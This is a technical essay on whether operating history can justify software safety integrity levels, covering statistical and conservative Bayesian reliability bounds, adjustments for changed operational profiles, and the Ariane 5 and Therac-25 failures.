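The 1993 papers assume that software failure rates exist and examine how low a rate anyone can demonstrate. Daniels and Tudor reject the statistics more broadly, in line with Tudor's earlier view that software either works or does not. They point out that the aviation guidance DO-178C does not allow safety assessors to treat a software level as a failure rate. If they are right, the problem affects SIL 1 as much as SIL 4, although they concede that the usual model might suit a simple interlock with no stored state.

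Besides citing the counter and the leap-day fault described earlier, Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin replied that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are practically the same experiment. That is true when each demand starts from the same state, but the objection has merit for a continuous controller. If a program fails after 1,000 hours because a counter overflows, and every recorded plant restarts it daily, no number of plants will reveal the fault. The applicant should therefore check that the recorded runs were at least as long as those in the new use.

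Defects also cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defect, so a failure in one component is a reason to expect more there. The formulas for records that contain failures treat each failure as independent, so clustering is a good objection to them, but it does not affect a failure-free record.

In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) distinguished misuse of a model from the questions of whether the model is valid and whether there is enough evidence. They called the leap-day example a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics, and they considered the model for demands reasonable for reactor protection systems. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B had to achieve only 10⁻³ failures per demand, because the plant had other protections, including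 a hard-wired secondary system. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated that figure, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, with high confidence.

Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on good development practice, formal proof and better requirements. They wrote that in nearly thirty years investigators had not blamed the loss of any passenger aircraft on DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini answered that thirty years of good experience is itself statistical evidence, and that Daniels and Tudor had not shown how much confidence it justifies in the next aircraft. Littlewood had estimated in 2015 that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of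 roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, but only after hundreds of millions of hours in service.

Rejecting the statistics also has a practical consequence, which Ladkin illustrates with a colleague's company. Software had not caused a failure in the company's industrial sensors in decades, but their design predated the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Without an argument from experience, the company would have to rewrite the software.

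The dispute continues. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls measuring software safety through random failures technically infeasible and unhelpful for finding design faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) repeats the usual answer that probability is necessary because triggers and future conditions are uncertain. The second view is more convincing on whether a failure rate exists, but the first is right that a rate does not help an engineer find what to repair.

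### Models without data

Derek Jones, a software engineer who studies such data, made a different complaint in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, a mailing-list thread about the Daniels and Tudor paper. Jones (2022) wrote that nobody had collected the data needed to validate reliability models, and that without it the choice between statistical techniques was "opinions all the way down". Ladkin (2022) answered that sound techniques exist, but that their preconditions are often hard to establish.

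The argument resumed that October, when Jones wrote that "we know practically nothing about the reliability of software" and asked for more work like Nagel and Skrivan's. He accepted that people had experience of software in service, but compared it to the thousands of years in which people experienced the weather without understanding it. Ladkin named several industry datasets, including Adams's. Jones replied that Adams's small dataset was still useful after forty years only because there had been so little progress. Ladkin thought that by acknowledging these datasets Jones had contradicted his own claim that such research was almost completely lacking.

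Jones overstated how little data there is, but his demand for validation is reasonable. Assessors can meet it at modest reliability levels by using a method Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993, which compares several models' predictions with a program's later failures to learn which models to trust. This is impossible at the highest levels because there are too few failures to compare. Butler and Finelli had already warned that a model that works in the moderate range may not work below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that experiments could never confirm a good model there, although they could expose a bad one. Jones's objection is therefore strongest for continuous functions at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

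### Limiting accidents instead of the failure rate

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) calculates that if testing shows only that each critical system on an airliner fails catastrophically less than once in 10,000 hours, and each aircraft has 100 such systems, the world's fleet could have 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40 a year, from all causes. Bishop attributes part of the gap to two facts that a fixed failure rate leaves out, namely that engineers correct faults after failures and that most failures do not cause an accident.

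Suppose that after each failure, engineers have a probability *p*(fix) of finding the fault and correcting it in every copy. On average, the fault then causes at most 1/*p*(fix) failures, however large the fleet. If there are *N* dangerous faults, and a dangerous failure leads to an accident with probability *p*(accident), then

expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ *N* × *p*(accident) / *p*(fix).

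The failure rate does not appear, because a fault that triggers often is also found sooner. This assumes that the operator grounds the fleet during each repair and that repairs introduce no new faults.

Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of correcting it after each failure and a 0.1% chance that a failure causes an accident. The limit is then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during the three months each repair takes, these figures rise to 21 and 0.021. Bishop calculates an average of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour over five years of growing sales, compared with 10⁻⁷ if nobody corrected the fault. He appears to have doubled the fleet's hours by mistake, since his formula for fleet growth gives 7.9 million, not 16 million. The average should be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is still a nearly fortyfold improvement.

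The first users bear most of the risk. In the example, the software may initially fail once in 10,000 hours. Bishop acknowledged that regulators and standards did not accept this kind of argument. He suggested using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults, because even if that claim is wrong, there is a 98% chance that the fault will never cause an accident. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues later addressed the early risk for self-driving vehicles by deploying them in stages, as safe operation builds confidence.

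Bishop's argument does not establish any SIL, because a SIL limits how often a safety function fails, while his formula limits the number of accidents. A plant owner also has to avoid counting the same protection twice, since the risk analysis that sets the SIL for a reactor trip may already count the relief valve and the operators. If nothing else remains to prevent an accident when the trip fails, *p*(accident) is one, and with Bishop's other figures the formula allows up to ten accidents before engineers correct the fault.

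## The combined-evidence position: history added to other grounds for confidence

An assessor who examines reactor trip software usually knows something about it already, because somebody has tested the program, read parts of its code or watched the same team's earlier products in service. Statisticians at City, University of London, argue that an operating record should update the confidence that this evidence justifies, not replace it. On this view, the reliability claim that a given number of failure-free hours can support depends partly on how much confidence the assessor could justify before those hours began.

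### Stating only part of a prior

Bayesian inference normally starts from a complete prior, which spreads the assessor's belief over every possible failure rate. The choice of prior matters little when the record contains many failures, but it can determine the result when there are none. For example, Littlewood and Strigini gave every rate equal weight, which led to their result that a system with no failures so far has an even chance of surviving as long again.

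Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubted that experts can supply a complete prior for critical software. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they predict every day and soon learn whether they were right. A software assessor sees few products and cannot tell, even from a long clean record, whether a trip's true probability of failure was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷.

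Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Peter Bishop and four colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and Salako and Zhao applied it to bursts of failures. The assessor might state only that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that statement. The method uses the least favourable of them, so anyone who accepts the statement and the failure model must accept at least the confidence that this prior gives.

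### A program that may have no dangerous fault

Strigini and Povyakalo's partial statement is a single number, *p*₀, the probability that the program has no fault that could make it fail dangerously in the intended use. They call this property fault-freeness. A fault-free program may still have harmless bugs, but its probability of failure on demand is exactly zero. Fault-freeness is plausible only for fairly simple software.

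The assessor says nothing about how bad the program is if it does have a fault. Suppose that in that case it fails each demand with probability *q*. After *t* demands without failure, the chance of surviving *n* more is

[*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *q*)ᵗ⁺ⁿ] / [*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *q*)ᵗ].

The denominator is the probability of the record, and the numerator is the probability of the record followed by *n* more successes. The guaranteed figure is the minimum of this ratio over all *q*. A single value of *q* is enough because Strigini and Povyakalo proved that replacing any spread of values with one that gives the record the same probability can only lower the result.

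The minimum lies at an intermediate value of *q*, where a faulty program is bad enough to fail in future but good enough to have survived so far. If *q* is close to one, a few successes rule out the faulty program, and if *q* is close to zero, the faulty program will hardly ever fail.

If *p*₀ = 0.5 and the future period is as long as the record, so that *n* = *t*, the expression becomes (1 + *u*²)/(1 + *u*), where *u* = (1 − *q*)ᵗ is the chance that the faulty program would have produced the clean record. The expression has a minimum of about 0.83 at *u* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. With 1,000 clean demands, the worst *q* is about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. For any *p*₀, the minimum at *n* = *t* is 2√*p*₀/(1 + √*p*₀).

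The table gives the guaranteed chance of no failure for other values, with the equal-weight prior for comparison. The same figures apply to a continuous controller, with hours in place of demands.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Future period a tenth of the record | Equal to the record | Ten times the record | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
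| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| None stated, all failure rates equally weighted | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |

An even chance of fault-freeness therefore raises the forecast from 50% to at least 83%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from one particular prior and the second from the worst of many. That is why the guaranteed figure falls below 50% when *p*₀ is below one in nine. If *p*₀ is zero, the guaranteed figure is zero however long the record, because nothing then rules out luck as the explanation for it.

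The last column explains much of the method's appeal for long-lived equipment. A fault-free program never fails, so the forecast cannot fall below *p*₀. Strigini and Povyakalo compare two ways to be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands. One is to demonstrate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per demand, which takes some 300,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence. The other is to justify a 90% probability that the system is fault-free.

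They did not expect regulators to accept *p*₀ alone. Few people would board an aircraft whose software had a 10% chance of containing a fault that could bring down one flight in a hundred. But a modest amount of failure-free operation makes such a fault unlikely, and faults that rarely cause failures matter less early in a fleet's life.

### Whether the failure rate meets a SIL

A good chance of surviving the next few years is not yet a SIL, which limits the failure rate itself. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the worst case for that question. In its simplest form, the assessor has prior confidence θ that the controller has no dangerous fault. The least favourable alternative is now a controller whose rate is only just above the limit λ, because that is the hardest unacceptable controller to detect. After *T* clean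 hours, the confidence that the limit is met is at least

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)exp(−λ*T*)].

For the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives the following requirements.

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Million clean hours for 95% confidence | Million clean hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.14 | 6.79 |
| 50% | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| 70% | 2.10 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 2.40 |
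| None stated, classical rule | 3.00 | 4.61 |

The required hours scale with the SIL as before. At the SIL 4 limit, the fleet of 2,000 controllers would need a little over four years instead of 17 if the assessor could justify 90% confidence beforehand. When the target is 95%, raising the prior from 10% to 90% reduces the required hours by less than the factor of ten that separates neighbouring SILs. But an assessor who began at 95% would need no operating hours, so the evidence for the prior deserves at least as much scrutiny as the operating log.

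People often read classical confidence as the probability that the controller meets its target. A 50% prior probability that the controller has no dangerous fault is one prior that justifies this reading, because the classical rule nearly matches the row for 50%.

A prior that gives the worst case for one question may be optimistic for another. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of an assessor who has no idea how bad a faulty program would be and so treats every value of *q* as equally likely. This assumption makes the average faulty program fail on half its demands, yet it is optimistic about future survival because a short clean record rules out most of the faulty programs. With *p*₀ = 0.5 and 1,000 clean demands, this assessor would forecast a 99.95% chance of surviving 1,000 more, whereas the worst case is 83%.

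### Where the prior confidence comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for *p*₀: a developer's history and the measured effectiveness of verification. If the same organisation has used the same process on a series of similar products, and none has shown a dangerous fault after long service and close scrutiny, the next product has a fair chance of being free of dangerous faults too. For verification, suppose that programs of a certain kind contain an average of two dangerous faults before checking, and that the checks find 95% of them, leaving an average of 0.1. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remains is exp(−0.1), or about 90%.

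Both arguments depend on knowing that earlier products had no faults left. Nobody can know this, because a long failure-free history shows only that a product's failure probability was very small. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the assessor to assume a very small failure probability instead of zero, a claim they call "quasi-fault-freeness". If that probability is 10⁻⁷ per demand and the record and forecast together cover 10,000 demands, the substitution changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point.

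Mathematical proof does not remove the doubt either, because the proving tool may be faulty or the formal specification may be wrong (Zhao, 2016, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*). Zhao also distinguishes the share of fault-free programs in a population from an assessor's confidence in a particular program. A supplier's history bears directly on that share, but the assessor still has to argue that the new program belongs to the same population.

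Data for such arguments are scarce. Strigini and Povyakalo admitted that general evidence on how well development methods work was not widely available, and thought their approach would first suit companies that keep good records of their own projects. Where data are lacking, an assessor has to consult experts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends formal procedures for this, such as asking experts how surprised they would be by particular failures. The result is still a judgement rather than a measurement, but the procedures make it easier to audit and less prone to bias.

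### The objection that this brings design evidence back

If applicants under Route 2S have to justify *p*₀ from the quality of the development, they need much of the evidence that the route was supposed to make unnecessary. A plant owner with a twenty-year-old controller and no access to its source code may be unable to justify any value of *p*₀.

Part of the reply is that Route 2S never accepted an operating record on its own. It also requires analysis and tests, which an assessor can use to support a prior. This evidence need not prove that the developers followed the standard, and it can come from work done after the software was written.

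A modest prior can also be enough if the record is long compared with the future period being assessed. At *p*₀ = 10%, a record ten times as long as that period guarantees a 90% chance of no failure during it. A weak record adds little to a strong prior when the forecast extends far beyond the length of the record. The applicant can therefore make up for less of one kind of evidence with more of the other, but needs some of both.

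Design evidence has the opposite weakness when it stands alone, because the safety case may be wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, which represents the bad case. Safe flights lower the risk noticeably because they make the bad case less credible, whereas proving a rate of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁷ for the good types would make no visible difference. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate that an assessor who is 80% confident in a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ needs 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case risk on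 the next demand falls to 10⁻⁴.

The objection is right about applicants whose only evidence is an operating log. Conservative Bayesian inference gives them no support for their claim, so they will prefer the classical formula, though it doesn't supply the knowledge they lack about the software. The method gives other applicants a reason to collect both operating history and other evidence, and lets them see which contributes more to their confidence.

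### What a single failure does

Once a program has failed dangerously, it cannot be fault-free. In Strigini and Povyakalo's model this removes *p*₀, and since the assessor said nothing about how bad a faulty program might be, the guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero. They defend this result as realistic because when a product reputed to have no design faults appears to have one, its owner normally takes it out of service and investigates.

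Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the general problem, in which the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and assigns a probability to each. The fault-freeness bound is a special case. They show that an assessor can remain confident after a failure only if they already had evidence that the program, even if imperfect, is very reliable. This fallback claim must be part of the original argument, because an assessor who adds it after the failure is fitting the prior to the result.

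Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much more evidence a cautious prior requires. Under the equal-weight prior, a system must handle 4,602 demands without failure to give a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to values below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. For the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. If the system fails on one demand in the record, the two totals become 9,229 and 52,320. Most of the confidence that the shorter record seemed to support therefore depended on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody had justified.

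The guarantee also depends on how much the assessor knows about the failures. The 2026 paper on operational data considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Suppose it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then a wrong one. An assessor who knows only that it failed would need roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and whose prior sets a minimum probability for each kind, would need about 10¹³. If the prior sets a minimum only for the two kinds together, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

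The assessor who knew least therefore reached the most optimistic conclusion, despite using the worst prior at every step. The paper's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every mixture of failure types consistent with the record and accept the lowest result.

### Nuclear protection, vehicles and defence

Nuclear protection systems suit the method best, because they can be simple enough for fault-freeness to be credible. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its life. With *p*₀ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful test demands, their formula gives at least a 99.6% chance that it will never fail. They cite the test plans for the European Pressurised Reactor as an example where tests might far outnumber the demands in a plant's lifetime.

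Self-driving vehicles are a harder case because they rely on machine learning for a complex task and cannot be expected to be fault-free. Zhao and colleagues replace fault-freeness with an engineering goal of about 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, the RAND Corporation's classical analysis required 275 million miles without a fatality. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

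The 90% would have to come mainly from simple backup systems that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Even then, the advantage soon disappears if there are fatalities. In an example with 43 fatalities, the conservative calculation requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical one. No number of miles without a fatality can support a claim that the rate is better than the goal, because the assessor's prior gives no reason to believe that it is.

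An operator can also use these bounds to decide how fast to expand a fleet, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Under the fault-freeness formula, an operator with *p*₀ = 0.9 who wants at least a 99% chance of no failure in the next stage can make that stage about 29% as long as all the failure-free operation so far.

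Ashmore (2014) approached the problem from the testing side in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government research body. Ashmore was concerned that engineers who assume perfect software improve the wrong parts of a system. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, which has probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. If engineers give the program an absurdly low failure probability such as 10⁻³¹, C appears to be the weak point. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, and the backup also fails with probability 10⁻², the pair contributes 10⁻⁴ and deserves attention first.

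Ashmore's test bench ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could try all of the about 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags in under four hours. For a small function with no stored state, such a test could justify a high *p*₀ without any record of how the developers worked, if someone can specify the right answer for every case. Exhaustive testing is probably the best answer to the Route 2S objection, but it covers only the smallest elements.

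### Whether any standard accepts the method

Annex D of IEC 61508 combines the two kinds of evidence when it suggests raising software's SIL based on its operating record, but the standard does not adopt the calculation. The annex's tables depend only on the target and the confidence level, so a carefully verified program needs as many operating hours as one of unknown origin. The regulatory guidance that Zhao and colleagues cite for Bayesian work suggests ready-made complete priors rather than the worst case consistent with a partial prior.

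In 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo wrote that many authors had recommended claims of correctness but that practitioners had not adopted them. In 2014 Ashmore thought standards were highly unlikely to require numerical reliability estimates, because the techniques do not suit every program. Ashmore also noted that the work did not represent Ministry of Defence policy. The 2025 and 2026 papers name no standard that accepts conservative Bayesian inference as a way to obtain a SIL. The 2026 paper proposes it as a supporting claim within a vehicle's safety case, alongside the development evidence that ISO 26262 already requires. An applicant under IEC 61508 could use it in the same way but would still have to satisfy one of the three routes.

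## Whether a new operating context voids the record

Every calculation so far, with or without a Bayesian prior, assumes that the software's operational profile will be the same in its new use as in the recorded one. The two always differ a little, because no two plants run exactly alike and each plant changes over the years. Engineers disagree about how much the profiles can differ before the record no longer counts as evidence. In that debate they often cite two failures, but both involved software that predates IEC 61508, so neither tested the standard's own rules.

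### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The designers had reused this system and its software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup.

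The part of the program that failed aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, after a late hold, the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a normal alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

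The alignment routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error. They protected only four to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software exception, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection.

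The good record on Ariane 4 had also made testing seem less necessary. The partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. The project had planned to include real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it already considered the units fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

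The record was tiny as statistical evidence. Schäbe and Braband count one hour for each of the 116 missions Ariane 4 flew up to 2003, although it had flown fewer by 1996. At 95% confidence, 116 failure-free hours support only a failure rate below 2.6 × 10⁻² per hour, about 2,600 times the SIL 1 limit. Even a far longer record would have been no better, because no Ariane 4 flight could have produced the value that caused the Ariane 5 failure.

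In the 2013 mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson said that Ariane 5 disproved the assumption that successful hours of operation can justify the safety of software. Ladkin replied that the flight had only broken a condition of the statistical method, because its inputs did not overlap at all with those of the earlier use. Ladkin was right about the method, but the project did make something like the assumption Leveson described. It did so informally, without a calculation that might have prompted someone to check the condition.

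The Board blamed specification and design errors in the software, while Le Lann argued in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the failure had a single cause, in system engineering. The distinction makes little difference to a proven-in-use argument. Code that was adequate in one rocket was fatal in another, so an assessor could not have judged it without knowing which rocket it would fly in.

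### Therac-25

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 radiation machines, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the company adapted the program from the software of an older machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, the company relied more on software and did not duplicate all of this hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the ground that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them.

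At the East Texas Cancer Center, one machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Its operator had become quick at typing prescriptions. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back and corrected it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time, which left parts of the machine set up for different treatments. Later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of 180. He died five months later. Another patient received a fatal overdose the same way in April.

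The machine had stayed in the same place, but its operational profile had probably changed, because an experienced operator edits faster than a new one. An assessor who compared only sites and equipment would have missed this change. The inputs to a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training, can also drift while the plant around it looks the same.

Leveson and Turner report that after the Texas accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in a Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using that machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries triggered the same software error. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

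The Therac-20 had therefore injured nobody through this fault. That record was accurate for the whole machine but misleading about the software, because the hardware had caught the failures. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, and that rewriting a program may often be safer than reusing it. Anyone comparing two uses has to count the protective equipment around the software as part of its operating context. Such equipment can also become less independent over time. Leveson observes in her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

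The Therac-25's own record was also short. Schäbe and Braband estimate a total of 100,000 treatments, from 20 machine-years of use at 250 days a year and 20 patients a day, and count half of them before the first accident. Those 50,000 treatments are well short of their requirement for SIL 1. At 95% confidence, 50,000 treatments without an accident support a failure probability below 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment. At exactly that probability, the next 50,000 would have brought three overdoses on average, and there were six. These figures are rough, and the excess could be due to chance, since six or more overdoses would occur about 8% of the time at that probability. Operators typing faster each year could also have caused it.

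### How similar is similar enough

On the strictest view, a record counts in a new context only if the operating profile is identical. Ladkin and Littlewood hold this view, and the 2016 specification comes close to it. Ariane 5 is good evidence for it. The unit, the routine and the 40 seconds of running after lift-off were all the same as on Ariane 4, and an engineer could easily have called the two uses similar. But almost nobody can meet the requirement. A plant that changes its raw material or hires faster operators no longer has an identical profile, and would lose the benefit of its own record.

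Schäbe and Braband ask only for a similar environment. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis of any differences. Analog Devices complains that the clause does not specify which differences matter, and suggests the temperature range, the clock speed, how fast the power supply ramps up and the spread of the input values.

Everyone on the Ariane 5 project knew that the trajectory was different, but an impact analysis would have had to trace its effects from acceleration to horizontal velocity, then to the horizontal bias, and finally to one unprotected conversion. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no direct reference in the source code to the reasons for leaving that conversion unprotected, and thought that the volume of documentation had hidden the decision from outside reviewers. It recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption about the values the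 software would receive and verify the range of every internal variable. It also wanted suppliers of mission-critical equipment to declare the restrictions on its use. An analyst who did all this would probably have found the fault, but the work requires the code or good design documents, and applicants under Route 2S often have neither.

Several researchers have tried to replace the choice between "identical" and "similar" with a calculation. An assessor who knows how the new profile differs from the old one can keep the record and raise the bound on the failure rate to allow for the difference. Wohlin worked on this problem in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, for software whose users change their behaviour or receive new services.

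### Correcting the bound

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) divides operation into non-overlapping classes and allows the software to have a different, unknown probability of failure in each.

Suppose a controller has run for 10⁷ hours without a dangerous failure, and spent 0.1% of that time, or 10,000 hours, in upset conditions such as start-ups and disturbances. The buyer's plant is less stable and will be in upset conditions 5% of the time. Write λₙ for the controller's dangerous failure rate in normal operation and λᵤ for its rate in upset conditions. The probability of the clean record is

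exp(−(9.99 × 10⁶ λₙ + 10⁴ λᵤ)).

At 95% confidence, the assessor can rule out any pair of rates that would make this probability less than 5%. The pairs that remain satisfy

9.99 × 10⁶ λₙ + 10⁴ λᵤ ≤ 3.

In the new plant, the overall failure rate will be 0.95λₙ + 0.05λᵤ, and the assessor needs its largest value consistent with the record. If all the permitted risk lies in normal operation, λₙ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the new rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it all lies in upset conditions, λᵤ is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the new rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Any mixture gives a rate between the two, so the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

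In general,

new bound = old bound × the largest ratio of new to old frequency in any class.

Here that ratio is 5% divided by 0.1%, or 50. The old bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ was in the SIL 2 band, but the new one is too high even for SIL 1, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁵.

Bishop and Povyakalo also express the correction as a loss of relevant experience. Dividing 10⁷ hours by 50 leaves 200,000 hours. These consist of all 10,000 upset hours and 190,000 normal hours, the same mix as at the new plant. The other 9.8 million normal hours do not lower the bound. The table applies the same record to other plants, with each level calculated from the upper limit of its band.

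| Time in upset conditions in the new plant | Largest ratio | Relevant hours | Bound per hour, 95% confidence | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 3.3 million | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 3% | 30 | 330,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

Two uses are therefore "sufficiently similar" for a particular claim if the corrected bound still meets the required rate. With this record, the upset share could rise about 33-fold before the controller lost SIL 1, but only 3.3-fold before it lost SIL 2. The same difference between two plants can therefore be acceptable for one safety function but not for another, and an assessor cannot tell this by comparing the plants alone.

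The corrected figure is the upper bound that the evidence supports, not a prediction that the controller will fail 50 times as often in the new plant. The software may handle upset conditions perfectly. Moving to a calmer plant barely lowers the bound, because the normal hours still set it at about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The correction must use the largest ratio, not an average, because a clean record does not show which class contains the fault. Ehrenberger has derived formulae for applying operating experience to new uses, including one based on the paths that execution takes through a program. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula of his, which in effect averages the classes, weighting each by its new frequency. The average and the maximum agree when the profiles match. In the example above, however, the hourly equivalent of that formula gives about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fifteenth of the true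 bound, and an assessor who used it would grant SIL 1 with a wide margin.

Bishop and Povyakalo test the two methods on a protection system that has passed 3,000 tests, only six of them from one rare class of demand. If the tests match the real demand profile, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure is 10⁻³ per demand. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, its share is 51 times what was tested, and their simple formula raises the bound to 0.051. The exact bound is 0.040; the simple formula is slightly pessimistic when a class has very few tests. They report 0.0021 for Ehrenberger's formula, although the formula as printed in their paper gives 0.0060, and both values are far too low.

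### Conditions missing from the record

The correction divides by the time the software spent in each class, so it is undefined if the software spent no time in a class that will occur in the new plant. In the inequality above, λᵤ would be multiplied by zero hours, so it could be arbitrarily large without making the clean record less probable. No number of additional normal hours would change this.

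As with the unrecorded inputs described earlier, a class of demands missing from the record can add at most its own frequency to the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the reactor trip has handled 3,000 demands correctly, which supports a bound of 10⁻³ on that probability, and one demand in 100 at the new plant will be of a kind missing from its record. The bound rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 band. Every Ariane 5 flight belonged to the missing class, so the Ariane 4 record could not rule out a failure probability of one.

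A missing class can also be hard to recognise. In Ladkin's temperature-sensor example, a shutdown after every hot spell had always cleared the error log in the old plants before it overflowed. Suppose those plants were hot for 0.1% of half a million hours, and the new one is hot for three hours a day. An assessor who sorted the hours by temperature alone would calculate

3 × 0.125 / 500 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour,

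or one in about eight weeks. The sensor in the example actually failed once a fortnight, four times as often. The classes were wrong, because hot hours that follow earlier hot hours without a restart in between had never occurred in the old plants at all.

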